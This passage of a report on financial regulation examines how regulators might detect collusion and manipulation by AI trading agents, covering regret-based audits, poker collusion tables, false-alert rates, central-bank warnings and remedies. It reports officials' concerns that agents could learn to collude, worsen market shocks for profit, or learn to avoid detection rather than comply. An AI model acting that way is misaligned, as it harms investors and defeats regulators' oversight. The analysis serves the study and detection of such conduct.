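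The audit works better when prices vary for no competitive reason. For example, Nisan and Zerah's two sellers switched together between prices of 4 and 36. Matching a rival's price of 4 is the best reply only if a unit costs 2, and matching a price of 36 is the best reply only if it costs 34. No single cost explains both prices, so the sellers would fail a test of swap regret.

Sellers can also pass the audit by ignoring information that would have led them to lower their prices. Hartline and colleagues accept both gaps because courts cannot read sellers' minds and have been reluctant to punish conduct that has a plausible competitive explanation. They call such conduct "plausible non-collusion". But a seller that charges too much fails whether it does so through ignorance or strategy, because the audit tests only whether a seller is competitive.

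The guarantee is statistical. With probability 1 − δ, the test passes every seller whose regret is at most a chosen target r̄ and fails every seller whose regret exceeds 2r̄, provided that the number of rounds is on the order of

(k p̄ / (α r̄))² log(k/δ),

where *k* is the number of possible prices, p̄ the highest price and α the lowest probability with which the seller uses any price. Halving the target regret requires four times as many rounds.

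Suppose a market maker chooses among five spreads and uses each at least 5% of the time. The regulator sets the target at 1% of the widest spread and accepts a 5% chance of error. The formula leaves out a constant factor. If that factor were 1, the audit would need about 460 million rounds, or nearly 80 years of trading at one decision a second. At 100 decisions a second, it would take about nine months. Exploration also costs the market maker money, because even if it already knows the best spread, it must use the other four at least 20% of the time. The follow-up study relaxes this requirement with a measure called pessimistic regret, so that sellers do not have to try every price.

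Poker-style solvers suit the audit fairly well because they already choose actions at random with known probabilities, which a firm can record. However, regret matching gives many actions zero probability, so the original version of the audit would not work without extra exploration.

The audit suits market makers less well. It assumes a fixed cost and a profit that depends only on the current round, but a market maker's main cost is what it loses to informed traders, and its profit depends on what later happens to the shares it holds. In the earlier Glosten–Milgrom example, a two-cent spread broke even if informed traders made up 11% of the trading. By the same arithmetic, a four-cent spread breaks even at 22%. A regulator that could not tell whether the informed share was 11% or 22% could not tell whether the wider spread was competitive. Realised spreads would help, because they reflect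 how far prices moved against the market maker after each trade.

### How poker researchers look for partners

*Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) presents a method for finding players who secretly help each other. The method uses a "collusion table" to measure the advantage colluding players gain, without assuming any particular pattern of play. The researchers tested it in poker.

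The following table is a simplified illustration of the idea. It lists how much each player's decisions changed everyone's expected winnings, in chips per 100 hands:

| | Effect on Ann | Effect on Ben | Effect on Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's decisions | +2 | +3 | −5 |
| Ben's decisions | +3 | +1 | −4 |
| Cal's decisions | −1 | −1 | +2 |

Ann and Ben help each other at Cal's expense. The investigator does not need to find a single suspicious hand, or to guess whether Ann and Ben share information about their cards or raise each other to drive Cal out.

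A regulator could try to build a similar table for market makers, but it would be harder to interpret. A poker site knows the rules and every player's cards, so it can calculate what a different decision would probably have been worth. A regulator would need a model of the market to do the same. And a market maker that quotes a wide spread helps every rival, whether it is colluding, cautious or slow. The method would be most useful if one firm consistently competed less against a particular rival than against others, and less useful if all the market makers in a share competed less with each other.

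### Why most alerts would be false

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alerts when the conduct is rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 traders are spoofing, and a screen detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the honest traders. It flags 18 spoofers and about 100 honest traders, so about 85% of its alerts are false.

Collusion is worse because it involves at least two parties. With 50 market makers in each of 500 shares, there are 612,500 pairs to check. The table compares the two screens, assuming that 30 of those pairs are colluding:

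| | Spoofing | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traders or pairs checked | 10,000 | 612,500 |
| Real cases | 20 | 30 |
| Real cases detected | 18 | 27 |
| False alerts | 100 | 6,125 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 85% | 99.6% |
| The same share if only 0.1% of honest cases trigger an alert | 36% | 96% |

These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. A second check helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it confirms 90% of real cases and clears 95% of innocent ones, about 16 spoofers and 5 honest traders remain. For collusion, about 24 colluding pairs and more than 300 innocent ones would remain. Running a deviation test on every remaining pair would be a large project, so a regulator would probably do better to start with shares that have few market makers, or with firms that use the same vendor.

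### Warnings about herding

Most official warnings about AI in trading concern herding, in which many programs buy or sell at once because they respond to the same information in the same way. Unlike collusion, herding does not require anyone to hold back from competing. Herding can make prices crash, while collusion can succeed in a calm market, so a test for one may fail to detect the other.

In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same triggers. The speech did not mention collusion. Breeden described simulations that the Bank is developing with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's Bundesbank to identify which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

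BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an ongoing project in which language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market and researchers compare their decisions with those of simple rule-based managers. The results should be informative about correlated investing, but less so about poker-derived systems, because the project is not designed to study self-play or competition between market makers.

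AI may not increase herding. Cook cites an experiment by Federal Reserve economists in which AI agents were less likely than human traders to ignore their own information and copy others. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that in November 2026 another Fed governor, Michael Barr, was still concerned about traders sharing a few models trained on overlapping data.

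### Warnings about collusion and manipulation

In *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described two imaginary neural networks. "Val" trades on estimates of what assets are worth, and many copies of it could make the market brittle and highly correlated. "Flo" predicts what other traders will do. Hall argued that Flo could learn to collude, and that it could also learn that unstable markets are profitable and so act to make a shock worse. Flo is much closer to a poker-style solver than Val is, because it models its opponents.

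In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). But in November 2026 Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Hall based the warning about collusion partly on Dou and colleagues' simulations and stressed that these were possible future risks.

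US officials have raised similar concerns. Barr warned in February 2025 that profit-seeking agents might converge on coordinated manipulation (Fitzgerald, 2025, *Top Fed official says AI's short-term potential is overhyped*). Cook discussed collusion and learned spoofing separately from herding, and noted that some researchers think collusion is very unlikely in real markets because it requires traders to use similar algorithms, and because a trader can make a lot of money by competing when others collude. That incentive to compete is weaker if rivals can punish the trader who does so.

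The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank considers their use in systemically important functions limited so far. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 46% of full-survey respondents had agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

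Human traders interviewed for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) were also sceptical, saying that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would protect their jobs for some time. These figures and opinions cover financial firms and traders broadly, so they are weak evidence about specialised systems such as EquiLibre's, which already trade large volumes.

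Regulators are adopting new surveillance tools. The CFTC announced in August 2025 that it would replace its 1990s surveillance system with software from Nasdaq. The FCA ran a contest in 2024 in which teams tested machine-learning methods for detecting market abuse. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, leaves most daily surveillance to national authorities, but its data strategy for 2023–2028 includes developing shared analytical tools. Cook says major trading platforms are also rapidly adopting machine learning to detect manipulation and collusion. Better software should help most with spoofing, because detectors can be trained on past cases. There are no confirmed cases of learned collusion in trading to train a detector on.

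### Remedies and their costs

Hall proposes testing trading programs in simulated markets with many other agents, and repeating the tests in case the programs lose what they learned or rivals change their behavior. He also suggests training programs on the regulator's rule book, then checking that they have learned to comply and not just to avoid detection. Such tests would delay updates and could expose valuable models to leaks. They would also burden small firms more than large ones, which might leave fewer competitors and make collusion easier. Training for compliance also sharply cut the profits of Byrd's programs.

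Kill switches are better suited to sudden failures. Hall wants firms to have them, and Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide version that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. But stopping several market makers at once would remove their quotes when other traders most needed them, and leave the firms holding positions they could not easily hedge. A switch would do little about collusion, because there would be no obvious time to use it.

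Changes to market rules could make manipulation less profitable without anyone having to detect it. For example, if an exchange charged a tenth of a cent for each share in a cancelled order, the spoofer in the order-book example, who displayed 5,000 shares to save $4, would pay $5 and lose money. But an honest market maker that cancels 49 of every 50 orders, each for 200 shares, would pay $9.80 in charges for every order that traded and earned $2. To cover the charge, it would have to earn almost five cents more on each share it traded, so investors would pay much wider spreads. A charge on only unusually large orders would do less harm, though it would also penalise investors with a genuine reason to place them.

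Exchanges could also display less of the order book, which reduced spoofing in Wang and colleagues' simulations but deprived honest traders of useful information. This might make collusion harder too, because rivals would take longer to notice undercutting, but the delay would have to be long to deter collusion between traders who interact many times a second.

A smaller tick size would remove one reason to keep spreads wide, but the threat of retaliation would remain. It would also let fast traders get ahead of a waiting order by offering a very slightly better price, which discourages others from displaying large orders.

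Keeping better records would be cheaper than most of these measures. A regulator could require firms to save each version of a trading program, along with its training reward, the simulator and the random numbers behind its decisions. Investigators could then run a deviation test on the program that was actually trading on a suspicious day, even if the firm had long since replaced it. Firms would have to pay for storage, and they would want strong protection for their trade secrets.
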